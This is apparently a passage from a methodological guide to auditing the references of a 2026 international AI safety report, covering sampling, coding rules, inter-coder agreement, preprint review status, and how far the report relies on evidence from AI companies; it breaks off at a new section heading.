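The estimated share of sources from industry is 66% based on the first block, 36% based on the second, and 16% based on the last fifty references (1402 to 1451), of which only eight have asterisks.

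The order of the references explains most of this. The first forty are nearly all about particular AI systems, grouped into language models, image and video generators, robots, biology models and agents. Most come from a table of AI products near the start of the report. Of those forty, 31 have an asterisk, which is unsurprising because developers are the obvious source of information about their own products. The next ten are mainly textbooks and classic papers on how such systems work, and two have an asterisk. References 151 to 200 deal largely with testing AI and forecasting its progress. The last fifty are mostly about how society can prepare for harm, a subject on which economists, disaster researchers and government agencies publish more than AI companies do.

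No single block of references can represent the whole list, and one from the middle is no more reliable than one from the start. Sampling is useful for questions that need a person's judgement, but not for counting asterisks, which a computer can do for the whole list in a second.

### How many references to code

In a random sample every reference has the same chance of selection. The standard calculation starts with the sample needed for a very large list:

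n₀ = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, e is the margin of error and p is the share the auditor expects to find. Setting p at 0.5 gives the largest answer, so it is the safe choice when nobody knows the share. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 384. The list has only 1,451 entries, so the auditor can adjust the figure downwards:

n = n₀ ÷ (1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ 1,451) ≈ 304

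If 40% of 304 randomly chosen references are preprints, the share in the full list is probably between 35% and 45%. With a random sample of 50, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. This margin can't be calculated for the blocks above because they weren't chosen at random.

Better still, the auditor can draw the sample chapter by chapter, in proportion to the number of references in each. This is easy because each chapter's new references are numbered consecutively. Sampling this way guarantees that every chapter is represented, but the results for single chapters will still be imprecise. A chapter that contributes 100 of the 304 sampled references has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. The auditor should also merge duplicates before drawing, or a work with two entries will have twice the chance of selection.

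Samples are poor at finding rare problems. If two of the 1,451 references were seriously wrong, a random sample of 304 would miss both 62% of the time. The checks for dead links and invented references therefore have to cover the full list. Finding no cases in a small sample is even weaker evidence that none exist. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found no independent verification in its ten-paper pilot, but the 95% confidence interval ran up to 27.8%.

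Coding every reference may be feasible anyway. At three minutes per reference, one person needs about 15 hours for the sample and 73 for the whole list. An audit with any funding should probably spend the extra week and a half, because other people could use the complete table to answer questions for which the sample is too small.

### The codebook

A codebook gives coders written rules for classifying each reference. For every column, it needs a question, the permitted answers, the place to look and a rule for awkward cases. Three references in the second block show why that last rule is needed. Reference 160 is listed under the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but its DOI leads to arXiv. References 167 and 176 list the companies DeepSeek and Google DeepMind as publishers, but their links also lead to arXiv. The table above has 21 arXiv preprints because it classifies references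 by named outlet, and classifying them by link would raise the count to 24.

Both rules are defensible, and the best solution is to record both answers:

| Column | Where to look | Rule for awkward cases |
|---|---|---|
| Named outlet | The printed reference | Ignore the link. If the reference names no outlet, enter "none" |
| Link destination | The page that opens | If the link is dead, enter "dead" and use a saved copy |
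| Type of document | The document itself | A company's paper in a conference volume counts as proceedings |
| Date | The first public version | Record the printed year separately if it differs |

The date rule matters surprisingly often. Reference 178 gives 2025 for a paper first posted in October 2024, according to its arXiv number, and reference 101 gives 2024 for one from January 2025. Some papers listed as preprints have since appeared in journals, a separate problem that no rule about links can solve.

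The codebook must also specify the denominator of each percentage. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an analysis of Australian policy documents on childhood obesity, in which 47% of the references were to obesity research and around 75% of that research was peer-reviewed. Peer-reviewed obesity research therefore made up about 35% of all the references. These figures don't show how many of the other references were peer-reviewed, so the peer-reviewed share of the whole list is unknown.

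The auditor should publish the codebook before coding starts, so that nobody can change the categories to suit the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* provides an example to follow. Its author registered a plan with five yes-or-no questions, a limit on the evidence a coder may use, a random sample from four research areas, and a second coder from outside.

### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

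Two people should then classify the same references. They can first practise on 30 references outside the sample, discuss where they differed and rewrite any unclear rules. After that, they work alone, without seeing each other's answers, until both have finished.

Some of their agreement will be luck, as the example of two people accepting sources at random showed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

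κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Those two people would score 0 despite agreeing 82% of the time.

For example, two coders could check whether each of references 151 to 200 is an arXiv preprint, one going by the named outlet and the other by the link.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
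|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| **First coder: no** | 3 | 26 | 29 |
| **Total** | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 47 of the 50, so observed agreement is 0.94. The first coder answers yes 42% of the time and the second 48% of the time. By chance they would both say yes in 0.42 × 0.48 = 0.2016 of cases and both say no in 0.58 × 0.52 = 0.3016, so expected chance agreement is 0.5032. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.5032) ÷ (1 − 0.5032), or about 0.88.

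Researchers often treat a kappa above 0.8 as strong agreement, but this cut-off is only a convention. Kappa also depends on the categories. If the same two coders sorted the fifty references into arXiv preprints, journals and proceedings, company documents, and institute reports, the same three disagreements would give a kappa of 0.91. An auditor should report kappa for each column, along with the table of agreements and disagreements behind it. The calculation must use the coders' answers from before they discuss their differences or ask a third person to settle them.

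A high kappa shows that the coders applied the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be bad. Two coders who followed the link for reference 160 would agree with each other, and both would wrongly list a conference paper as a preprint.

Language models can do much of this work. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, Anthropic's Claude prepared verdicts on 326 doubtful references and the author then reviewed them, although no second person checked the results. A model can reasonably serve as one of the two coders. Two runs of the same model can't replace both, because they are likely to make the same mistakes and kappa would count those as agreement.

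### Publishing the data

The auditor should publish the original reference text, the cleaned table, the codebook, both coders' first answers, the final answers and any computer code. If the audit uses a sample, the auditor should also publish the random seed, the number that lets others draw the same references again. The auditor should save and publish copies of the search results too, since indexes change and a later search may give different results. Copyright shouldn't be an obstacle for the 2026 safety report. The UK government released it under the Open Government Licence, which allows reuse with attribution, apart from any material the report marks as an exception.

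Open data also lets other people catch the auditor's mistakes. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported a false 17.0% rate, which was discovered after a reader asked how it fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors. The author went back to the archived data and traced each of the 939 supposed phantoms. None was a fabrication, and 652 were real works that the references had identified correctly.

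## Measuring reliance on preprints and other unreviewed work

The simplest measure of a report's reliance on preprints is the share of its references that it lists under a preprint archive. For references 151 to 200 of the 2026 safety report, this is 21 out of 50, or 42%. Some of those 21 papers passed peer review after they were posted, so 42% overstates the share of unreviewed papers. But the 50 references also include 13 company and institute documents, most of which probably never went to a journal or conference. Adding those would raise the share to 68%.

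To find out how much of the evidence had outside review, an auditor has to look up the history of each work.

### Reviewed papers that look like preprints

Reference 47 introduced the Vision Transformer, a model that processes images with a design first used for text. Clare and colleagues list it as a 2020 arXiv paper. It also passed review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where it appeared as Kolesnikov, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021), *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*.

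Reference 196 is harder to trace because its preprint and conference versions have different titles. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a language model bigger and training it on more text. They tested their answer by building a model called Chinchilla, and researchers usually call the paper by that name. Its arXiv record shows a single version, from March 2022, under the original title. The conference NeurIPS accepted the study as *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* and gave it an Outstanding Paper award.

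Both reviewed versions existed years before the 2026 report, so its writers could have cited them. They probably saved the arXiv version, as many researchers do. A tally based on the outlets named in the citations would still count an award-winning conference paper as unreviewed.

### Finding the reviewed version

Most computer science preprints get published. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 of them posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. About 66% were published under the same title and 11% under a new one. The arXiv records gave a DOI or a venue for only 28.7%, so an auditor who relied on those records would miss well over half of the published papers.

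These rates may not hold for an AI risk assessment report. The preprints it cites are newer and have had less time to get through review, and the publication rate fell over the decade that Lin and colleagues studied. But report writers tend to cite well-known papers, and well-known preprints are more likely to get published. The median published preprint had ten citations, compared with one for the median unpublished preprint.

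Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich (2023), in *PreprintResolver*, built a tool that finds published versions of arXiv papers. An auditor can adapt their procedure:

1. Open the arXiv record and read the DOI, the journal reference and the authors' comments. When Bloch and colleagues checked 100 matched papers by hand, the comments named the venue for 46.
2. Look up the arXiv number in Semantic Scholar, a search index that often links a preprint to its published version even if the title has changed.
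3. If there is no link, search for the title in Crossref, OpenAlex and DBLP, a bibliography of computer science. Accept a candidate if turning one title into the other takes single-character edits amounting to less than 5% of the longer title, and if more than 70% of the authors match.
4. Reject any candidate that is only the preprint again. DBLP also lists arXiv papers, under the name CoRR.
5. For papers still without a match, search the websites of likely conferences for the lead author and the main terms.
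6. Have a person compare the authors and abstracts, then record the venue, the date, and whether it was a journal, a main conference or a smaller workshop.

The third step fails for Chinchilla. Its two titles have 46 and 70 characters, so turning one into the other takes at least 24 edits, or 34% of the longer title. An auditor would have to find that match through the second or fifth step. The author rule also has to allow for some differences, because records are inconsistent. Google's own page for the Vision Transformer paper puts a different author first and leaves out two of the twelve names in reference 47. The remaining ten are 83% of the total, enough to pass.

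Searching several indexes finds more published versions of preprints than searching one. Bloch and colleagues found published versions of 603 out of 1,000 computer science preprints that had no publication details on arXiv. Searches of DBLP alone found 511 of them, and searches of OpenAlex alone found 299. When they checked 100 papers by hand, every paper had at least one plausible match, but nine had two candidates, and for three of those, at least one candidate was wrong or untraceable. They recommend the search tool they used for single lookups that a person then checks, and advise against running it on long lists unsupervised.

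Papers whose titles changed on publication are the hardest to match to their preprints. Lin and colleagues trained a language model to recognise them, and it was right 78% of the time in tests, against 50% for an earlier method. The model is reliable enough to suggest matches but not to confirm them. Its errors also make the 11% figure above approximate.

A paper may have been reviewed even if the auditor finds no reviewed version. It may have appeared somewhere the indexes don't cover, or reviewers may have read it and rejected it. The auditor should therefore write "no reviewed version found" and give the date of the search.

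### Reporting three categories

Suppose a random sample of 304 references contains 128 preprints, 104 papers from reviewed journals and conferences, and 72 company, institute and government documents that never went to either. The auditor finds reviewed versions of 58 of the preprints. The results would look like this:

| Category | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, and cited in reviewed form | 104 | 34% |
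| Reviewed, but cited as a preprint | 58 | 19% |
| No reviewed version found | 142 | 47% |

The raw preprint share in this example is 42%. Preprints without a reviewed version make up 23% of the sample, and works of any kind without a reviewed version make up 47%. A journalist could call any of these numbers "the unreviewed share", so the auditor should publish all three with their definitions.

Each preprint in the middle category needs the publication date of its reviewed version. If that version came out after the report's cut-off, the writers could only have cited the preprint. Reference 167, the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, appeared as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a reviewed version that September. The report's cut-off was in December, so the writers could have cited the reviewed version.

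Coders can also overcount reviewed work, because journals publish a lot of material without peer review. Reference 76, on AI models that solved Olympiad mathematics problems, is a news story in *Nature*. Coders can tell from its identifier, because *Nature* starts its codes for news and comment with "d41586" and those for recent research papers with "s41586". The codebook's document-type column should therefore separate news from research.

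It is hard to say what share is normal. The nearest comparison is a preprint that covers AI policy research from the United States, Europe and South Korea between 2015 and 2024. It draws on roughly 13,400 papers in Web of Science, a large index of academic literature, that contain the keywords "AI" and "policy". According to its yearly tables, the share of papers across the three regions that cite at least one arXiv preprint rose from about 4% in 2015 to 45% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024.

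This shows that the habit spread quickly, but it gives no benchmark for a reference list, because a paper with one preprint among a hundred references counts the same as a paper that cites only preprints. The search probably also caught technical papers, since "policy" is a standard term in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. The study relies on a single database and includes no statistical tests, and its text and tables disagree in places. For 2018, the American share is 31% in the table and about 10.5% in the text. The study links the rise to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT only by comparing dates.

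### What peer review changes

Researchers, mostly in medicine, have tested the value of peer review by comparing preprints with later versions of the same study. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* examined 139 studies that existed in more than one version. The results changed in 30% of them and the conclusion in the abstract changed in 24%. In 21%, the change in results was important, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least 10% or the finding gained or lost statistical significance.

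Peer review can't account for all of that. Only 66 of the 139 studies had a journal article to compare, and many of the comparisons were between two versions of a preprint. In a third of the comparisons where results changed, the sample size changed too, which suggests the researchers had collected more data.

*An evaluation of the preprints* compared 60 early preprints on the 2022 mpox outbreak with their published versions. In 42% of cases, the published abstract highlighted different results, usually by adding some. At least one aspect of the methods changed in 73%, but this includes small changes such as a more exact study period. More tellingly, the statistical analysis changed in 15 of the 36 studies that described one.

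Outside medicine, *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) applied five measures of text similarity to arXiv papers and found very little difference from the published versions. This is limited evidence that the papers' claims stayed the same, because changing "reduces" to "may reduce" at a reviewer's request, or correcting one number in a table, can alter a claim considerably while leaving the text nearly identical.

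All these comparisons leave out preprints that never got published. Keeping bad papers out of journals is a large part of what reviewers do, and nobody can measure it by studying only the papers that got in.

The medical percentages probably don't transfer to machine learning. Doctors writing early in an outbreak were often still receiving patients, while a machine learning team usually reports finished experiments. Conferences do most of the reviewing in machine learning and decide within a few months, which leaves authors less time to add new work. An arXiv citation may also lead to a text that the authors had already revised for reviewers. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 56% of the arXiv copies of papers from top computer science conferences were posted before or during review, and the other 44% afterwards.

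An auditor could measure the effect directly on the preprints behind a report's main findings. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* offers a suitable design. It compares medical preprints cited in four leading journals, as they stood when the citing articles came out, with the published papers. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* has a usable scale for grading the differences, from a minor alteration of a main conclusion, through a distinct change, to a contradiction. If the finding is a number, the auditor should compare the estimates, as Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) did for drug trials in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*. Some machine learning conferences, including ICLR, also publish their reviews, so the auditor can read the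 reviewers' objections.

The Chinchilla paper shows how much reviewers can miss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways. Two methods gave about 20 tokens (pieces of words) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The third, which fitted an equation to the results, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, with remarkably small margins of error.

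In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts, then refitted the equation. Their margin of error was about 50 times wider than the original. Because margins shrink only with the square root of the number of experiments, matching the original precision would have taken 50², or 2,500, times as many training runs, about 600,000 in total. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors then confirmed the cause, a setting that made the fitting software stop too early.

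With the error fixed, the equation also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the paper's main advice still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested that advice further and found it robust. But the conference reviewers had approved and rewarded a paper with an error that outsiders later found from a plot of the data.

### Whether reports should cite preprints

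The best argument for citing preprints is that there is often nothing else to cite. References 188 to 191 in the 2026 list describe four tests of how well AI performs paid work. All four appeared between September and November 2025, and hardly any conference could have reviewed them before the December cut-off. A rule that admitted only reviewed work would have left governments with older tests of older models. For many new models, the developer's preprint or system card is the only technical description available.

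A strict rule allowing only reviewed work could also keep errors in circulation. Besiroglu and colleagues released their correction as a preprint. When it came out, a report following that rule could have cited a prize-winning paper's faulty estimates but not the correction.

Repetition can make a result look established when nobody has checked it. Suppose a preprint reports that a safety method blocks 95% of attacks. Five later papers mention the figure in their introductions, and a survey repeats it, citing those five. A report writer who finds the number in six places may reasonably think it is well supported, but it still comes from only one experiment.

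For *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) ran a structured search for papers on the harms of large AI models. The search returned many preprints, some of which both reviewed and unreviewed papers had cited extensively. They advise caution about the findings. They used their sample only to map the concerns that researchers raise, which is a safer use of preprints than relying on them to measure a risk.

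Reviewed work can also become accepted while it still contains errors. Other researchers had taken an interest in the Chinchilla estimates before anyone found the error in them, both for theories of why bigger models perform better and for calculating how to divide computing power between training a model and running it. The danger is greater with preprints, because the first person to cite one may also be the first outsider to read it closely.

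A risk assessment report can make this worse. An official who quotes the report will cite the report itself, and few people will read the reference list where the word "arXiv" appears. Clare and colleagues already mark company papers with an asterisk. Adding a second symbol for works without a reviewed version would take little effort once somebody had matched preprints to their reviewed versions.

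### Institute reports and blog posts

Research institutes self-publish much of the evidence on AI capabilities. Reference 129 is a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers, and the list links to it on METR's blog. Reference 151 is a METR post on how results vary across types of task. Reference 193 is a set of interviews by Epoch AI, and reference 194 is an analysis by the research group Forethought of whether automating AI research could set off very rapid progress. Calling them all "grey literature" would hide the difference between an experiment like reference 129 and reference 194, which is largely an argument about the future.

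Format says little about quality either. A blog post may summarise months of careful work, and a handsome PDF may have had no critical reader at all. It is more useful to record what kind of checking took place:

| Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Who could have stopped publication? | Outside reviewers, colleagues, nobody, not stated |
| Does the document name people who commented? | Yes, no |
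| Can outsiders get the data and code? | Yes, partly, no |
| Did the authors revise it after criticism? | Yes, no, not known |
| What kind of evidence is it? | Experiment, measurement, survey or interviews, argument |

The paper by Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked for Epoch AI, is a good case to practice on. They thank six people for suggestions, but offering suggestions doesn't give someone the power to block publication, so the answer to the first question is "not stated". They published their code and revised the paper after hearing from Hoffmann's team, and the revision explains the cause of the error. A coder would label the paper "no reviewed version found" unless a search turned one up, but readers have better grounds for trusting it than that label suggests.

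Review practices differ between institutes and may vary between documents from the same institute. The auditor should therefore code each document separately and accept "not stated" as an answer instead of guessing from the institute's reputation. Institute reports that also have a link to arXiv, such as METR's paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete (reference 98), should go through the same matching procedure as other preprints.

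### Judging how much a preprint matters

Readers need to know which of the report's conclusions depend on unreviewed work, and the share of such work in the whole reference list doesn't show this. The auditor can start with the headline findings, meaning the statements in the executive summary and any list of key developments. For each one, the auditor finds the matching passage in the chapters, lists the sources cited there and sets aside any that only repeat another, so two preprints that report the same experiment count as one.

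| Role of the unreviewed source | Other support | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Example or background | Any | Low |
| Evidence for a point in a chapter | Reviewed or independently repeated work | Low |
| Evidence for a point in a chapter | None | Medium |
| Evidence for a headline finding | Reviewed or independently repeated work | Low |
| Evidence for a headline finding | None | High |

For example, page 10 of the 2026 edition states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. This presumably rests on METR's measurements. If the auditor finds that no reviewed study and no other team supports the figure, the claim belongs in the bottom row, even if the rest of the chapter cites few preprints. A high rating means that one undetected mistake could overturn the finding, not that the finding is wrong. The auditor should therefore check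 that source before any other and ask whether readers can tell from the report's wording that the finding depends on it.

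## Measuring reliance on work by AI companies

Clare and colleagues use asterisks to mark some of their sources as company work. An auditor who only counted the asterisks would include some papers wrongly and leave out others. They would also miss influence that doesn't appear in a list of authors, such as funding, access to data and comments on drafts.

### What the asterisk covers

Clare and colleagues use the asterisk only for "industry-affiliated references", which are papers that a for-profit AI company published or that have more than half their authors at such companies. A paper with ten authors therefore gets an asterisk if at least six work at such companies, or if one of the companies published it.

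They don't define "AI company". They mark two reports by the consultancy McKinsey (references 93 and 276), including a 2020 report on making computer chips. They don't mark a 2019 report on deepfakes by Deeptrace (reference 303), a start-up that sold software for detecting them and surely has a better claim than McKinsey to be an AI company.

The definition also doesn't specify how to count an author who works for both a university and a company. The auditor should use the affiliations on the paper's title page and put these authors in a separate column, so that others can see whether the way they are counted changes the result. The auditor can't resolve these cases from the reference list because it prints at most 18 names per entry.

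### Marks that look wrong

The list marks the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model inconsistently, which readers can see without researching anyone's employer. The preprint (reference 167) has an asterisk and the *Nature* version (reference 270) doesn't, although DeepSeek's researchers wrote both.

Other cases depend on where the authors worked:

| Reference | Asterisk | Where the authors worked | Does it meet the definition? |
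|---|---|---|---|
| 26, PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots | No | Mostly Google | Yes |
| 27, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules | No | Mostly Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs | Yes |
| 43, the paper that introduced the transformer | No | Google, for six of the eight | Yes |
| 218, on predicting what large models can do | No | Anthropic | Yes |
| 220, on abilities that appear as models grow | No | Mostly Google | Yes |
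| 24, Octo, a model for controlling robots | Yes | Mostly universities, with a few at Google DeepMind | No |
| 25, OpenVLA, another robot model | Yes | Universities, Google DeepMind and Toyota's research institute | Unclear |
| 36, OpenScholar, a tool for searching research papers | Yes | Mostly universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI | No |
| 304, a survey about deepfakes | Yes | The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body | No |

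OpenVLA is a difficult case because several of its authors had two employers, and it isn't obvious that a carmaker's research arm is an AI company. OpenScholar is easier because the list treats the Allen Institute inconsistently. Reference 101, on the institute's own OLMo 2 language model, has no asterisk. The error in reference 304 is odd because one of its four authors, Helen Margetts, is a senior adviser to the report.

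### Why the errors form a pattern

The company papers without an asterisk in the table all appeared in journals or at conferences. The wrongly marked ones are all cited as preprints. The same pattern runs through the first 400 references:

| Outlet named in the reference | References | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Journal, conference or book | 136 | 0 |
| Anything else | 264 | 105 |

If the asterisks were spread evenly, about 36 of the 105 would be in the top row. A lower number would be unsurprising, since companies publish much of their work as preprints, system cards and web pages. But zero can't be right, because at least 13 of the 136 have mostly company authors: the five in the table, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, and references 49, 63, 71, 118, 119, 135 and 180.

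Whoever added the asterisks probably checked only the works that hadn't appeared in a journal or at a conference. They may have seen the asterisk as a warning about unreviewed company claims, or followed an older rule. To check for an older rule, the auditor should compare the 2026 definition with any note at the start of the reference lists in the 2024 and 2025 editions (p. 91 and p. 230). A rule that counted authors only for preprints would explain the pattern if the team kept using it after changing the definition.

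Adding the 13 missing papers raises the count from 105 to 118, and removing four that don't seem to qualify (references 24, 36, 304 and 327, the last by university researchers) lowers it to 114. The company share of the first 400 references then rises modestly, from 26% to about 29%. This isn't an estimate for the full list, because the first 400 references cover only the background chapter and the start of the chapter on risks.

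The error is much more serious for reviewed work alone, where correcting it raises the company share from zero to about 10%. A health official who looks for independent, peer-reviewed evidence by skipping preprints and anything with an asterisk could still end up with references 118 and 119, two *Nature* papers in which Google researchers tested Google's own diagnostic AI.

The pattern would also distort comparisons over time. The Vision Transformer and Chinchilla papers both have asterisks, and Clare and colleagues cite both as preprints even though reviewed versions exist. If the next edition cited the reviewed versions and the team marked references the same way, both asterisks would disappear. The report would seem to rely less on companies even though the same people wrote its sources.

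Two coders should record the affiliations for every reference from its title page, without seeing the asterisks. The auditor can then calculate what share of company papers Clare and colleagues marked, separately for preprints and reviewed work, and what share of the marked papers qualify for the mark. The corrections above are provisional until this check is done.

### Recording more than authorship

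Even a perfectly applied asterisk would treat very different sources alike. An auditor can learn more by recording five things about each source:

| What to record | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Share of authors at AI companies | All, more than half, half or fewer, none |
| Company funding, including free computing power | Yes, no, not stated |
| Data or model access that only a company could grant | Yes, no |
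| Company power to change or stop publication | Yes, no, not stated |
| Whose product the work assesses | The company's own, a rival's, both, neither |

Authorship alone isn't enough to measure reliance on AI companies. Reference 354, a study of ChatGPT use and emotional well-being, had 11 authors, four from OpenAI and the rest from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It correctly has no asterisk, because fewer than half worked at OpenAI. But it assesses OpenAI's own product and relies on usage records that only OpenAI could provide.

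Company funding can be even harder to see, because counting authors doesn't reveal it. Reference 281 is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. Epoch AI later acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to most of the problems.

Nearly everyone who wrote the transformer paper worked at Google, but researchers everywhere have since built on the design, so Google's interest in the original results hardly matters now. An auditor who ranked sources by company authorship would still trust this paper less than the ChatGPT study.

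The most useful figure is probably the number of safety claims that rest only on a company's assessment of its own product. To get it, the auditor has to count claims in the text instead of entries in the reference list. For example, reference 407 is Meta's account of its own platforms during the 2024 elections. Meta's authorship matters more if Clare and colleagues use this account alone than if they use it alongside the independent analyses in references 405 and 406.

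### What medicine has learned about sponsorship

The best evidence on how company money affects research comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

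The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and they did better at keeping participants and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. An auditor therefore can't assume that a well-run company study is free of bias. A company can run a trial flawlessly but compare its treatment with a weak rival, or it can decide not to publish a trial with disappointing results.

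Cochrane's own experts have disagreed about how to use this finding. In a 2013 editorial, the statistician Jonathan Sterne argued against making funding a standard item in Cochrane's tool for judging bias. Sterne thought reviewers should look directly for the ways a sponsor can distort a study, since funding isn't a flaw in itself. Lisa Bero, who worked on the Cochrane review, argued in a companion editorial that funding should be included. Bero's case is stronger for an AI audit, because Sterne's approach requires details of methods and unpublished results that AI companies often withhold.

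The medical figures can't be used to correct AI results, because what counts as a favourable result is fairly clear across drug trials but differs between AI tests. A developer gains from a high score on a programming test, but it would usually prefer a low score on a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, although an alarming result can also help it advertise how powerful the model is. The auditor has to write down which result would suit the company before looking at the company's findings.

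Individual studies are also hard to compare. In reference 123, a randomised trial at Google, engineers using AI finished a task about 21% faster. In reference 129, METR's trial, experienced programmers using AI took 19% longer. Sponsorship may not explain the difference, because Google gave its engineers an assigned task, while METR's programmers worked on software they already knew well. To isolate the effect of sponsorship, an auditor would need many pairs of studies that tested the same model on the same kind of task.

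### Evidence that only companies have

A report that excluded company evidence would contain much less information about how people use AI. OpenAI can study millions of ChatGPT conversations (reference 117), and Anthropic can see how teachers use Claude (reference 120). References 391 to 394 describe how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic caught people misusing their systems. An outside researcher might discover some of those cases from the victims' side, but couldn't see what the attackers typed. Only developers have a full record of what they trained their models on.

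Company researchers sometimes report results that don't suit their employer. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on paid work (reference 188), a model from its rival Anthropic came first.

But companies choose which of these records to publish. A report on misuse covers only the cases that a company looked for, detected and was willing to disclose. Four such reports in the reference list can establish that misuse happens, but not how common it is or whether the company that published the most cases has the worst problem or the best detection.

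Where possible, the auditor should look for an independent measurement of the same thing. Reference 239, for example, uses a survey to estimate how many Americans have adopted generative AI, so it doesn't depend on any company's logs. When no such measurement exists, the report's writers can at least state where the evidence came from in the sentence that uses it. Clare and colleagues do this in their list of key developments when they write that "security analyses by AI companies indicate" that attackers use AI. In the same list, they write that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly, but they don't say who counted them, and the figure presumably comes from the companies too.

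### Safety claims that outsiders can't check

Company evidence is easier to trust if outsiders can repeat the test. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that outsiders are least able to do this for the claims that matter most. They distinguish descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a test, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. They say developers usually publish enough for outsiders to check ordinary machine learning results, but almost nothing that would let them check a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

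| Type of claim | What an outsider would need | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmful requests | The requests, the scoring rules and the exact model version | The requests and the instructions to the people scoring |
| Safety training made harmful answers rarer | The training setup and the model before that training | Most of the training and testing setup |
| Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The test procedure and the level that counts as dangerous | The procedure and the reason for choosing that level |
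| The model poses little risk to infrastructure | The scope and method of the assessment, and who did it | A clear method, and any access for independent testers |

The table condenses Vishwarupe and colleagues' judgement of typical practice. They didn't measure how often each item is missing, and their example for the first row, HarmBench, is a poor one because that test's harmful requests are public. So an auditor shouldn't quote the table as a finding about any particular company, but can use its middle column as a checklist.

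They also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness. No major developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

Even relatively open companies leave gaps in what outsiders can check. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic still redacted key parts of its risk report and relied substantially on internal methods, but they credit the company with using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one test so that others could repeat it.

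Developers have a good reason to keep some material private, since a detailed test of whether a model can help build biological weapons could itself help somebody build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS. Authors would publish the test materials if that is safe, and otherwise show them to approved reviewers in confidence. If they can't do either, they could still describe the result, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe.

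An auditor can also check how a report words companies' safety claims. Suppose a company tests its model in private and announces that the model gives no meaningful help with weapons. A report can fairly say that "the company reported finding no meaningful help," but it shouldn't state as fact that the model gives none. For each company safety claim, the auditor should record whether anyone can repeat the test, only approved outsiders can, or nobody can. If nobody can, the auditor should check whether the report attributes the claim to the company or states it as fact.

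### Company reviewers

Companies can also influence a report by commenting on its drafts. Clare and colleagues list 18 organisations as industry reviewers, and at least eight of them have their own work among the first 400 references: Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

An auditor who looks only under "Industry" in the acknowledgements will miss some company staff. The list of informal reviewers gives no affiliations, but it includes Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Both are authors of Google DeepMind papers that the report cites (references 176 and 100).

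None of this shows that a company added a citation or softened a sentence. Any report on advanced AI would mention the leading developers, and their staff are well placed to correct mistakes about their own systems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* thanks no companies for comments, but comparing its references with the 2026 list would prove little because the scope and the available evidence changed so much between the two.

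A better comparison is between reviewing and non-reviewing companies within the 2026 edition. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent, Nvidia, Mistral and xAI all have work in the list, but none is named as a reviewer. If the secretariat released the draft that companies saw, an auditor could check whether the reviewing companies gained more citations than the others between that draft and the final text. The auditor should also compare the sentences about each company's products in the two versions, since a reviewer may care more about removing a criticism than adding a reference.

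### The dispute over the UN panel

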